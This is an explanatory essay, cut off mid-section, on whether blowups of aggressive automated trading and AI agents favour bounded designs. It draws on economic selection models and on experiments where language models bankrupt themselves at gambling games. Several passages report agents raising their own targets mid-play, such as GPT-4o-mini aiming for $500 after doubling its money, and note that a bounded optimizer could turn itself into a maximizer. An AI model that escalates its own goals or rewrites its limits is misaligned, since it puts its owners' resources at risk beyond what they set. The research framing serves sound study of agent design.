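# Whether costly blowups of aggressive automated agents favor bounded designs

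## The question, its terms and the argument to be tested

Automated agents are programs that act for their owners without asking permission at each step. Occasionally one loses a fortune in under an hour, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. Do such losses eliminate the most aggressive agents and leave bounded ones, which stop once they have achieved enough?

One answer is yes, because blowups weed out agents that always seek more, and over time the agents still in use are those with limits built into their design. The rival answer is that owners who survive a disaster put controls around the agent but leave its purpose unchanged. The question extends beyond trading. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes the effect of competition on the kinds of AI agents that developers train and deploy as an important problem that economists have the tools to answer.

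### Three trading programs

Suppose a firm with $10 million of capital can choose among three trading programs. The first is instructed to earn as much as it can. The second is the same program with a loss cap, a separate control that shuts it off once it has lost $200,000 in a day. The third stops trading for the day when its profit reaches $20,000. These are the unlimited, capped and target programs.

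The unlimited program has a *maximizing aim*, an objective that always ranks more of some quantity above less. After a profit of $20,000, it still trades for the next hundred dollars. The capped program has the same aim, but its loss cap is a *guardrail*, a limit that someone imposes on an agent from outside without changing its aim. Without the cap, it would trade just as the unlimited program does. The target program is a *bounded design* because its own decision rule limits how far it pursues its aim.

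An *aggressive agent* is one that pursues its objective with large stakes, high speed or wide freedom of action. Aggression describes an agent's conduct, which may not match its aim. The unlimited program is a maximizer, but with only $500 to use it is harmless. The target program could borrow heavily to make its $20,000 by ten in the morning. On a bad day it might double its stakes repeatedly to get back to the target, since it has a stopping point for profits but none for losses.

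So a target is a weaker safeguard than it looks. *Soft optimizer*, an online article on such designs, gives the example of an AI tasked with making at least one car pink. If the AI accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, a plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes, however extreme the means. An agent able to modify itself could also meet its target by becoming a maximizer.

Other bounded designs limit the means as well. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her alternative, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the trades a human might place, weighted by how likely a human is to choose them. It ranks the actions by expected utility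 (the average score of the outcomes, weighted by their probability) and picks at random from the top slice. If the slice is the top tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. Taylor also found that plain quantilizers do badly in repeated games, which is a concern for an agent that trades every day. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and explores agents with no utility function.

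A *blowup* is a sudden loss large enough to threaten the operator's survival or do serious damage to others. *Ruin* is a loss that takes capital to zero, so whoever suffers it cannot continue. If the firm with $10 million loses $6 million in a morning, that is a blowup, but the firm can still open the next day, whereas losing all $10 million would ruin it.

The last two terms, *selection* and *learning*, describe ways in which the mix of designs can change. Selection changes the mix because some designs disappear or grow more slowly than others. Learning changes it because surviving operators alter what they use. Suppose ten firms use the unlimited program and ten use the target program. If blowups bankrupt four of the unlimited firms, selection raises the target program's share from 50% to 62.5%, although no firm has changed its program. If those four firms instead survive and switch to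 the target program, learning raises its share to 70%.

The economist Alchian (1950) drew much the same distinction in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. The environment can adopt the firms that happen to suit it, or firms can adapt by copying successful rivals and by trial and error. He illustrates pure adoption with travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, though none of them had any foresight.

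Selection can act just as blindly on AI agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set groups of twenty language-model agents to do arithmetic over 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task. Each began with 1,000 units of currency. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In one market every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and every token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote cost one unit. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in its fifth.

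Average token use in that market fell to 160. Accuracy, which had no price, fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that write out less of their working get more sums wrong. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or had any memory, so none could have learned. Rewording the prompts does not explain the fall either. When the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, though with ten runs that rise was not statistically significant.

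This matters for blowups because they penalize an agent's conduct, and its aim only indirectly. If aggressive conduct and maximizing aims are as closely correlated as length and accuracy were in this experiment, removing the aggressive agents will also reduce the number of maximizers, whether or not anyone cares about aims. The experiment doesn't show whether that correlation exists. It used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers wrote the rule by which successful prompts spread, whereas in a real market somebody has to copy what succeeds.

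### The market selection argument

The original argument from selection favours the maximizer. Alchian wrote, "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A firm had only to do better than its actual competitors, as the fastest runner wins a race in which everyone loafs. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a business that behaves as a profit maximizer would, for whatever reason, prospers and expands, while one that does not tends to lose its resources. Economists may therefore treat the firms they observe as maximizers. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes two ways in which non-maximizers are supposed to fail. Their losses use up their retained earnings, or investors decline to fund them.

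Some models support Friedman. In Luo (2009), *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, each firm enters a market with a randomly drawn output that it can never change, and leaves if its wealth turns negative. When firms are small relative to the market and entry costs are low, the long-run survivors are very nearly those that drew their profit-maximizing output and also have the best technology and the most favourable demand. But Luo's firms face only pressure from competitors after entry, not random losses, so nothing in the model resembles a blowup. With random earnings, the result can reverse. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved that a profit-maximizing firm in their model is certain to fail in finite time.

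### The argument for bounded designs

The claim that blowups favour bounded designs extends that reversal from firms to automated agents. It needs four premises.

1. Agents that push harder blow up more often.
2. The losses outweigh what these agents earn between blowups.
3. The losses fall on those who chose the agent, and remove or deter them.
4. Those who remain replace the aim and do not merely add a guardrail.

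The first premise is about how agents behave and the conclusion is about how they are designed, so the argument also has to assume that agents with maximizing aims act more aggressively. That seems plausible for the three programs on an ordinary day, since the unlimited program can always use a bigger position and the target program needs only one big enough to make $20,000. It is less obvious on a day when the target program is behind.

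For the second premise it helps to put in some numbers. Say the unlimited program earns $25,000 on an average day without a blowup and the target program $15,000, since it sometimes falls short of its target. Over 250 trading days the unlimited program comes out $2.5 million ahead. If it also suffers a $6 million blowup every four years, that costs $1.5 million a year and it is still the better choice. At one blowup every two years the cost is $3 million a year and the target program wins. The two break even at one blowup every 2.4 years. (This assumes that the target program never blows up, and that the firm lives through each blowup to collect the next year's profits, which ruin would rule out.)

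The third premise can be false even when the first two are true. The person who picked the unlimited program may have taken a bonus in the good years and moved on. The loss may fall on customers, trading partners or strangers whose systems the agent damaged. In these cases, the people who decide what to run next feel little of the harm. When the loss does reach them, it can work through selection, by closing the firm, or through learning, by frightening its managers.

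The two rival answers disagree about the fourth premise. Someone could accept the other three and still expect guardrails to win. The capped program, for example, avoids the worst losses and keeps all the gains from good days, and the firm can add the cap in an afternoon without changing the trading strategy. Selection alone gives no reason to expect otherwise, because a capped program that escapes ruin survives just as the target program does, and it may grow faster.

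The opposing argument is that a cap protects only against losses that somebody foresaw, and only while it works. The program is still designed to pursue any profitable course the cap allows, including one whose risks don't appear in the daily profit and loss. If guardrails fail often enough, firms that rely on them will keep blowing up, and their owners will eventually have to reconsider the program's aim or lose the business. The failure rate at which this happens depends on the same calculation as the second premise, with the capped program in place of the unlimited one.

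### What each answer predicts

If blowups favour bounded designs through selection, firms that run aggressive maximizers should close or shrink more often than others, and firms with bounded designs should take over their business. If blowups work through learning, the firms should stay open and change their aims. The change should appear in the quantity that the program's code maximizes, the reward that a developer uses in training, and perhaps the bonus formula of the people who run the agent. Instead of "as much as possible", these would specify a level to reach or a rule that confines the agent to ordinary actions.

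The guardrail answer predicts more loss caps, order-size checks, off switches, blocked commands and human approvals around an unchanged objective. It also predicts that most firms that suffer a blowup will continue with the same strategy, under old or new owners, and that loosening a limit will immediately bring back the old behaviour. Trading records could also help distinguish the designs. A target program's daily profits should bunch around $20,000, with hardly any days far above it. A capped program's results should bunch near a loss of $200,000, and it should still have some very good days.

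Closures alone would be weak evidence on whether blowups favour bounded designs, because a bankrupt firm's successor may run the same unlimited program with a better cap. Selection can favour a bounded design only if somebody already runs one, just as Blume and Easley note that a market without profit maximizers cannot select for them. What new entrants copy is therefore as informative as which firms fail.

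The first answer could still be true even if no firm ever rewrote an aim. Alchian stated explicitly that selection predicts a change in the characteristics of the set of firms, and does not imply that any one firm changes. The evidence therefore has to cover the population, including firms that have disappeared and can no longer describe what they ran.

The reverse mistake is to take an aggressive program's ten years without a blowup as proof that its design is sound. Alchian showed why with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing, on average, by chance alone. Until we know how many aggressive programs started out and how large their risks were, a long-lived one may also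 have survived by chance.

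## Why a profit-maximizing firm can be certain to fail

Dutta and Radner concluded from a simple model that a profit-maximizing firm can be certain to fail, whereas Friedman argued that bankruptcy happens to firms that don't maximize profit. In the model, a firm's capital rises and falls at random, its owner takes money out, and the firm closes when the capital is gone. Nobody in it is incompetent or greedy for risk, which makes the result hard to dismiss but also makes its lesson for automated agents less direct than it looks.

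### Capital as a random walk

The firm starts with liquid capital y. Its yearly earnings are normally distributed with mean m and variance s. Earnings add to capital, and the owner can withdraw money but never add more. When capital reaches zero, the firm is permanently bankrupt. Before withdrawals, capital follows a continuous-time random walk that drifts upward by an average of m a year.

Suppose the owner takes out a constant amount w each year, like the holder of a bond with a fixed coupon. If w is smaller than m, the probability that the firm never goes bankrupt is

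1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s]

where exp[x] is the number e raised to the power x. If w equals or exceeds m, the probability is zero.

Suppose m = 1 and s = 4, with money in millions of dollars and time in years. The firm earns $1 million in an average year with a standard deviation of $2 million, so it loses money in about three years out of ten. If the owner takes out $0.5 million a year and the firm starts with $4 million, the exponent is −2 × 0.5 × 4/4 = −1, and the firm survives forever with probability 63%. If it starts with $12 million, the exponent is −3 and the probability is 95%. Each additional $4 million of starting capital multiplies the chance of failure by 0.37. The worked numbers in this section were calculated for this reference from Dutta and Radner's formulas and standard results on random walks.

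A firm that faces random losses forever can still have a 95% chance of never failing. This firm keeps half of its average earnings, so its capital tends to grow, and the larger its capital, the less likely any run of losses is to use it all up. The risk of failure is therefore concentrated in the early years.

### What the profit maximizer does

Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected sum of all future withdrawals, each discounted at the market interest rate r. At 5% interest, a dollar withdrawn ten years from now counts for about 61 cents. After bankruptcy there are no more withdrawals. Dutta and Radner rejected defining profit as earnings because the best policy would then be never to withdraw anything, which would keep the firm earning for as long as possible but leave investors with nothing.

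The owner therefore has to weigh a dollar in hand against a dollar left in the firm. Let V(y) be the profit that the best policy yields when the firm holds capital y. One more dollar inside the firm raises V by its slope, V′(y), and a dollar taken out is worth 1. So the owner should leave money in while the slope exceeds 1 and take it out once the slope falls to 1. An extra dollar is worth more to a firm close to bankruptcy than to one with plenty of cash, so the slope falls as capital grows and reaches 1 at a single level, b. The best policy is a *barrier policy*, which pays out all capital above a fixed level, here b, and nothing below it.

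The barrier itself follows from a short calculation. Below b nothing leaves the firm, and its value has to grow at the rate of interest, which gives the equation

r V = m V′ + ½ s V″

where V″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Together with V(0) = 0, since a bankrupt firm is worth nothing, this forces V to be proportional to exp(θy) − exp(−λy). Here θ and −λ are the two roots of ½ s x² + m x − r = 0. At the best barrier V″ is zero, and that condition becomes

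exp[(λ + θ)b] = λ²/θ²

For m = 1, s = 4 and r = 0.05, the quadratic is 2x² + x − 0.05 = 0, so θ is 0.0458 and λ is 0.5458. The right-hand side is then about 142. Dividing its natural logarithm, 4.96, by λ + θ = 0.5916 gives a barrier of 8.4. The profit maximizer lets capital build up to $8.4 million and pays out everything beyond that.

### Why failure is certain, and how long it takes

The barrier keeps capital from ever exceeding $8.4 million, however well the firm does. Each year there is therefore at least some small, fixed chance p that losses will wipe the firm out. The probability of surviving n years is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, and the expected life can't exceed 1/p years. The owner who withdraws $0.5 million a year avoids certain ruin because the yearly chance of ruin falls as capital grows, fast enough that the total chance over all future years stays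 below one.

Dutta and Radner's formula for the expected life of a firm with barrier b, starting from capital y, is

a[1 − exp(−2my/s)] − y/m, where a = (s/2m²) exp(2mb/s)

With the barrier at 8.4, a is about 132, and a firm that starts at the barrier lasts about 121 years on average, so certain failure can be very slow. How long the firm lasts depends greatly on the owner's patience, because an owner who discounts the future heavily takes money out sooner and keeps a thinner reserve.

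| Interest rate | Barrier ($ million) | Expected life from the barrier (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.2 | 893 |
| 5% | 8.4 | 121 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 28 |

The theorem concerns the very long run, and over shorter periods a profit-maximizing firm can be more likely to survive than one that makes steady payouts. Consider two firms that start with $4 million each, one that maximizes profit at 5% interest and one that pays out $0.5 million a year. After ten years, the maximizer has an 85% chance of still being in business, compared with 72% for the steady payer. The maximizer does better because it pays out nothing until it reaches $8.4 million, while the steady payer pays from the first day. The steady payer becomes more likely to have survived only after about 44 years. If both start with $12 million, however, the maximizer immediately pays out the $3.6 million above its $8.4 million threshold,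 and its chance of failing within ten years is more than 5%, compared with 1% for the steady payer. A record of a decade or two could easily show maximizers outliving all other firms even if the theorem applied to them exactly.

Owners also have a good reason to want the maximizer. Starting from $4 million, its withdrawals have an expected present value of $14.9 million, about twice the steady payer's $7.3 million. The steady payer survives by accumulating money that its owners never receive.

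### A careful maximizer still fails

In the calculation so far, the owner could choose only when to take money out. Dutta and Radner also let the owner choose among projects with different means and variances. Suppose a safe project has mean 0.8 and variance 2, and a risky one has mean 1 and variance 4. When capital is close to zero, the profit maximizer picks the project with the highest ratio of mean to variance, here the safe one (0.4 against 0.25). An owner who cared only about survival would make the same choice. At the barrier, the maximizer picks the project with the highest mean, whatever its variance. Between these two levels, under somewhat stronger assumptions, the risk it accepts rises steadily with its capital.

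So the firm fails because it pays out spare capital in good times and then has a run of losses longer than its reserve can cover, not because it gambles to get out of trouble. This only partly supports the first premise of the argument for bounded designs, that agents that push harder blow up more often. The maximizer does take more risk when it is rich, but it is still certain to fail when its projects are fixed, as in the 121-year example.

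Not all the survivors are bounded designs. The owner who takes $0.5 million a year treats that amount as enough, but an owner who maximizes the probability of survival is still a maximizer, and has the best chance of staying in business. Dutta and Radner stress that their non-profit-maximizing firms may well have an objective that they maximize. Their theorem covers only firms that maximize discounted payouts, so it doesn't show that maximizers in general disappear.

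A guardrail also works surprisingly well here. Suppose a lender forbids payouts until the firm holds $12 million, and the owner still maximizes profit within that rule. The firm's expected life rises from 121 years to about 793, both counted from the barrier. If the firm has $8.4 million when the rule takes effect, its value to the owner falls by about 9%. Failure is still certain, as it is under any barrier policy, but an expected life of about eight centuries is safe enough for most purposes.

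### Who would fund a firm that doesn't maximize?

Investors want returns, so they might fund only profit maximizers, and then the survivors would never get started. Dutta and Radner's answer depends on how much the firms differ.

Each firm has a potential rate of return, the most it could yield per dollar invested if its owner maximized profit. The capital market sets a going rate. A firm whose potential just matches the going rate must maximize profit or it gets no capital. A firm with higher potential can attract capital without maximizing profit. Suppose the market demands $1.20 of expected present value for each dollar invested and the firm could produce $1.50. Its owner can give investors 80% of the maximum and use the rest for something else.

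The owner can leave their share of the payouts in the firm. In Dutta and Radner's example, the owner copies the profit maximizer's policy but pays out only the investors' share and draws nothing personally. When the maximizer would have gone bankrupt, this firm may still hold the money the owner never took. From then on it pays out a fixed amount below its average earnings, like the steady payer. It then has a positive chance of surviving forever, and its investors have received the market return.

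Such firms can exist only if the going rate is below the highest potential rate. Dutta and Radner show that this holds if productivity is dispersed, meaning that only a negligible share of firms is at the very top, or if starting a firm involves no sunk cost. They consider it realistic that at least one of these conditions holds.

Even if new maximizers are founded every year, firms that will never fail eventually outnumber them. The number of maximizers levels off at the number founded per year multiplied by their expected life, while the number of firms that will never fail keeps growing. But this can take a long time. If ten maximizers start each year at the barrier of $8.4 million, their number settles at around 1,200. If only one firm that will never fail is added each year, it takes about twelve centuries for those firms to match that number.

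Bankruptcy also has to mean something. If investors would refill the firm's account for free after every disaster, no loss would be final. Dutta and Radner argue informally that costly refinancing is enough. A profit maximizer is certain to run out of money, so either its owners scrap it at that point or they refinance it again and again. If the cost of doing so rises from one rescue to the next, they will eventually give up. (How often real firms are scrapped after a blowup is a separate matter, for a later section.)

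The one exception is when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Every investor can then get the top rate, so nobody will fund a firm that offers less, and only profit maximizers get money. They still go bankrupt, one after another, and other profit maximizers replace them. Any delay in copying leaves some dispersion, and so some room for other kinds of firm.

Software is closer to this exception than a factory is, since a developer can copy a trading program or an AI agent in minutes. But the exception requires copying the earnings as well as the code, and a thousand copies of one trading program would compete for the same trades. Secret data, licences and access to customers also take time to reproduce. In an AI deployment, "capital" could be the cash held against losses or anything else that absorbs mistakes, such as customers' patience or the hours of human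 review that catch an agent's errors before they do damage. "Withdrawal" would then mean using up that reserve for gain, for instance by dismissing reviewers after some quiet months. A company that always trims its reserve back to the same comfortable level is following a barrier policy, and if the reserve behaves at all like the capital in the model, a bad enough run will eventually exhaust it. On this reading, the people who deploy the agent make the withdrawals. An agent whose score is its own account balance has no reason to pay anything out, so the theorem applies first to its owner.

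The survivors may not take over a real market. A firm that hoards capital without limit is an attractive takeover target, and Dutta and Radner concede that this threat may restrain over-accumulation. They also left competition for customers out of their model, and their preliminary work suggested that such competition neither guarantees that profit maximizers survive nor makes their failure certain. They mention a related model in which survival-seekers come to dominate by number, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. Wealth is arguably a better measure than the number of firms for judging which automated agents run the world's trades or write its software, and by that measure selection in that model favours the maximizers.

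### A model in which the maximizers win

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, reached a result much closer to Friedman's. Each firm in their basic model has one owner and can grow only by reinvesting its earnings. In every period the owner divides the firm's revenue between consumption and inputs, and the firm sells the resulting output in the next period. Firms follow different decision rules, and some waste part of their budget. There are no random shocks, and owners foresee prices correctly.

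Under these conditions, if two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently uses its money better, the other firm's share of total capital goes to zero. Suppose one firm returns 10% per period and the other 8%, and their owners reinvest the same fraction. If the firms start with equal capital, the weaker one has 14% of their combined capital after 100 periods and 1% after 250. It becomes negligible without ever blowing up or closing.

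The two models disagree less than they seem to. In Blume and Easley's, "profit maximization" describes how well a firm turns its inputs into revenue, and how much the owner takes out depends on the owner's taste for consumption. Dutta and Radner include withdrawals in their definition of profit, and those withdrawals cause the firm to fail. Withdrawals also matter in Blume and Easley's model. If an impatient owner reinvests 90% of revenue at a return of 10%, the firm shrinks by 1% a period, while a patient owner's firm that reinvests 95% at 8% grows by 2.6%, so the less efficient firm wins. Patience can compensate for a poor decision rule in this model, much as a low rate of withdrawal keeps a firm alive in Dutta and Radner's.

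The other big difference is that Dutta and Radner's firm faces random shocks, while Blume and Easley's firms do not. Without shocks, a cash reserve has no value as insurance, and bad luck can't ruin a firm that uses its money well. The models also differ in returns to scale. Each of Blume and Easley's firms can double its output by doubling its inputs, so it always has a good use for another dollar. Dutta and Radner assume that additional capital earns less and less, which is why their owner at some point prefers to take it out. An automated trading program looks more like Dutta and Radner's firm in both respects, since its results are highly random and most strategies stop working beyond a certain size.

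Even without shocks, profit-maximizing firms do not always survive, because prices change as firms grow, and a firm that is profitable at today's prices may lose money at tomorrow's. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms make two goods that consumers want in nearly fixed proportions. The two efficient firms take turns making too much of their own specialty, and the resulting price swings drive both of them out, leaving only the two inefficient firms. A newcomer with an efficient technology also loses its money in this market, even if it starts with a third of all capital.

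Adding a capital market doesn't ensure that profit-maximizing firms prevail either. If all investors forecast correctly, they never fund a wasteful firm, so there are none for selection to eliminate. If some forecast badly, wasteful firms survive for as long as those investors do. Blume and Easley construct a case with two investors. One always puts part of his money into an inferior technology, and the other forecasts the prices that would hold if everybody were rational. Those forecasts are wrong for the market that actually exists, so the first investor is never driven out unless the second starts with more than 99.9% of the wealth.

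Blume and Easley note that uncertainty changes the analysis, as Dutta and Radner's work shows, and conjecture that with random profits the kind of market they model would favour firms with the highest expected logarithm of revenue. This is a criterion of long-run growth, and it also matters when an agent chooses how much to bet.

### What people do in the maximizer's place

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (2014), the economist Ryan Oprea put human subjects in charge of Dutta and Radner's firm. Each subject controlled a cash account that moved up or down by a fixed step five times a second, slightly more often up than down. Before each period, the subject set a barrier, and the computer paid out any cash above it. If the account hit zero, it stayed there until the period ended. Each period ended at a random time, and any cash left in the account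 was lost. The random ending has the same effect as an interest rate, since it makes money in the account worth less than money already paid out.

*Supplement to “Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment”* (Oprea, 2014) gives the experiment's instructions and pay rates. Subjects earned 5 cents for every point of withdrawals above 30 in a period, and nothing for staying solvent. They played 40 periods in the main experiment, and the supplement adds longer runs with other parameters.

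The barrier that maximized expected earnings was 7 in both settings, so a subject who cared only about money would choose it in either one. A subject who chose 7 had a good chance of reaching the end of the period without going bankrupt in the high-survival setting, but only a 15% chance in the low-survival setting.

Subjects in the high-survival setting moved decisively towards the best barrier. Those in the low-survival setting set it too high and kept it there, so they left cash in the account that they would probably never collect. The additional runs, with survival rates of 88% and 33%, showed the same split. In one of these the best barrier was 10.8, and in the last tenth of the periods the median subject chose about 24. (With the parameters of that run, Dutta and Radner's continuous-time formula gives a barrier of 10.9, so the laboratory game is a close copy of the model.)

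Oprea showed that risk aversion doesn't explain the hoarding. Cash left in the account is at risk, because a run of losses or a sudden end of the period can wipe it out. A very risk-averse subject should therefore empty the account immediately and accept certain bankruptcy. Hoarding made the median subject's earnings both lower and more variable. Oprea concluded that people have a bias towards survival itself, and more feedback didn't remove it. When each barrier applied to four independent accounts at once, so that at least one would survive about 80% of the time at the best barrier, subjects still hoarded as much as before.

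Oprea's experiment was a laboratory game with small payments. Managers of real firms have jobs and reputations to protect, which could lead them to hold even larger reserves, or smaller ones if their bonuses are badly designed. But if the bias is as widespread among managers as it was among Oprea's subjects, human-run firms hold larger reserves than profit maximization requires and survive longer as a result. A program that computes the profit-maximizing barrier would set it at 7, not 14. So a firm that hands the decision to an optimizer may lose a margin of safety that its managers had been keeping by mistake.

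## Whether aiming higher makes AI agents go bust more often

Oprea's subjects kept more cash in the account than would have maximized their earnings. Language models, by contrast, tend to keep betting when they should stop in games where they can lose everything. Several experiments since 2025 have measured how often this bankrupts them. These experiments test the argument's first premise, that agents that push harder blow up more often, and the assumption behind it, that agents with maximizing aims push harder.

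### The slot machine experiment

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues had six language models play a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the player lost an average of ten cents per dollar bet. Before each round, the model could bet or stop and keep its balance. Four of the models were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and two were open-weight (LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). By "addiction" the researchers mean a pattern of play that fits clinical criteria, such as raising bets to win back losses, and they don't claim that a model feels any craving.

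In half of the conditions every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own stake, from $5 to $100. The researchers combined each kind of betting with 32 prompts, made by including or leaving out each of five short additions. One told the model to set its own target and follow it, and another told it to maximize its reward. The other three suggested a hidden pattern, gave the payout or gave the odds of winning. Each model played 50 games in each of the 64 conditions, or 3,200 games in all.

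With fixed $10 bets, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games. When they chose their own stakes, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, and every model did so more often than with fixed bets. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing a stake from the effect of being able to bet far more than $10. Losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and the models with fixed bets stopped after two to nine rounds on average, so they had hardly any chance to go broke.

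### The size of the bets and the freedom to choose them

To separate the two changes, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum bet. One group had to stake the maximum every round, and the other could stake any amount up to it. They tested three of the commercial models at maximums of $10, $30, $50 and $70, with all five additions in the prompt and 50 games per model in each group. On average, the models that could choose their bets went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 percentage points at $10 and 45 points at $70.

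They did so while betting less per round. When GPT-4o-mini could choose any bet up to $70, it bet about $21 on average and went bankrupt in 40% of games. When it had to bet exactly $70, it never went bankrupt, mainly because it bet in only 36% of games and never bet again after a first loss. The large compulsory bet apparently discouraged play, so this comparison is less clean than it looks.

Gemini gives a better comparison, since it played all 50 games in both groups at that maximum. When bets were compulsory, it staked $64.50 a round, lasted about three rounds and went bankrupt in 20% of games. When it had a choice, it staked $47.90, lasted about six rounds and went bankrupt in 62%.

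The researchers then added the freedoms one at a time for LLaMA. With a compulsory $70 stake, it went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it could choose a stake once and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5%. When it could choose a new stake every round, still with a $70 maximum, bankruptcies jumped to 85%. Raising the maximum to $100 did not increase them further (80%). LLaMA's average stake in the 85% condition was only $31, but it played 16 rounds on average and always bet again after its first loss. So it went bankrupt through a long series of moderate losing bets, and being able to choose a new stake after each loss kept the series going.

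The size of the stakes still matters. In a second game, described below, the maximum bet was the strongest influence on bankruptcy, which rose from 6% to 47% as the compulsory stake went from $10 to $70. In that game, the freedom to choose a stake mostly prolonged play. Prompts matter too. Without the five prompt additions, two of the three commercial models in the equal-maximum test never went bankrupt at any maximum, whether or not they could choose their stakes. An agent that can set its own stakes is much more likely to go bankrupt if its instructions also give it a reason to keep playing.

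### Being told to maximize and being told to set a goal

The second game, called investment choice, tested which instructions provide that reason. In every round the model could leave with its money or pick one of three gambles. One paid 1.8 times the stake half the time, another paid 3.6 times the stake a quarter of the time, and the riskiest paid nine times the stake a tenth of the time. All three lose ten cents per dollar on average, so a model that picks the riskiest gamble gets a wider spread of outcomes but no better average return.

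Lee and colleagues tested six models with four prompts: a plain baseline, one that told the model to maximize its balance, one that told it to set its own goal, and one that did both. The models together played 2,400 games with each prompt. They went bankrupt in about 19% of games with the baseline and maximize-only prompts, and in about 36% with the two prompts that told them to set their own goal.

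| Model | Slot machine, $10 bets | Slot machine, free stakes | Investment choice, no goal instruction | Investment choice, goal instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
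| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

*Share of games that ended in bankruptcy. The investment columns combine the prompts with and without the instruction to maximize.*

This is a problem for the argument for bounded designs, because a target is supposed to be the modest alternative to getting as much as possible. Part of the explanation is that the models raised their target during play in nearly half of the games with the goal instruction. On a stricter count that includes only goals a model states outright, the figure is 25% to 37%, compared with almost none without the instruction. In one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200 and then decided to aim for at least $500.

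In a game that loses money on average, a player who starts with $100 has at most an even chance of reaching $200 before going broke, however they vary their stakes. The chance of reaching $500 is at most one in five. A model that keeps playing until it reaches its target therefore runs a large risk of going broke. It also has a reason to take riskier gambles, and the share of choices that went to the riskiest option rose from 26–32% to 38–42%. The target program in the first section has the same weakness on a bad day.

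The doubling is an average, and the effect varied widely between models. The goal instruction added 16 to 33 points to the bankruptcy rates of the commercial models, but only 4 points for LLaMA and almost nothing for Gemma. The data from the two GPT models are also less reliable, because many of their replies hit a length limit before they reached a decision, and the researchers' software then took the last option and amount mentioned. Claude and Gemini, which finished their replies, together went bankrupt in 34% of games at baseline, 39% when told to maximize, 53% with a self-set goal and 57% with both. The effect of the goal therefore remains without the GPT data, and the instruction to maximize may have added a little.

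In the slot machine, that instruction clearly mattered. When the two open-weight models could choose their stakes, it raised the share of the balance they bet each round by 5.6 percentage points, about as much as the goal instruction did (5.0 points), and bankruptcies rose with both instructions. The flat 19% therefore applies to only one game.

"Aiming higher" can thus mean at least three things. A developer can instruct an agent to maximize something (instructed maximizing), let it set its own goals (goal freedom), or let it choose its own stakes (stake freedom), and can do any of these without the others. Stake freedom raised bankruptcies in all six models on the slot machine. Goal freedom roughly doubled bankruptcies in the investment game, mostly because of the commercial models. Instructed maximizing had no measurable effect in that game, but it raised the risk on the slot machine when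 the model could also choose its stakes. The first premise is about how hard an agent pushes, which is closest to stake freedom, and these games support it. They give much less support to the assumption that a maximizing aim makes an agent push harder.

An agent that maximized its expected money would never bet in either game, because every bet loses on average. Lee and colleagues told five of the models this in the prompt, and added that stopping at once maximizes expected value. With free stakes up to $70, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero and LLaMA's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the prompt. The bankruptcies came from maximizing badly, which complicates the link between higher aims and going bust. To find out whether a good maximizer runs a greater risk of ruin, we need games in which bets make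 money on average.

### Football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is such a game, built from real football odds, though winning at it is hard. Each agent started with a bankroll, scaled to £100,000 in the reported results, and bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time. It could write code, build statistical models from decades of match data and retrain them as results came in. Its task was to maximize the long-run growth of the bankroll. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, which could be as small as a penny. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%.

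Five models played five runs each, and every model lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing.

All the agents had the same aim, so it can't explain why only some were ruined. That aim should also prevent ruin, because the score is the logarithm of final wealth divided by starting wealth, which makes losing everything infinitely bad. The benchmark is named after the Kelly rule, a formula for sizing repeated bets to get the fastest long-run growth. The rule never stakes the whole bankroll on a bet that could lose.

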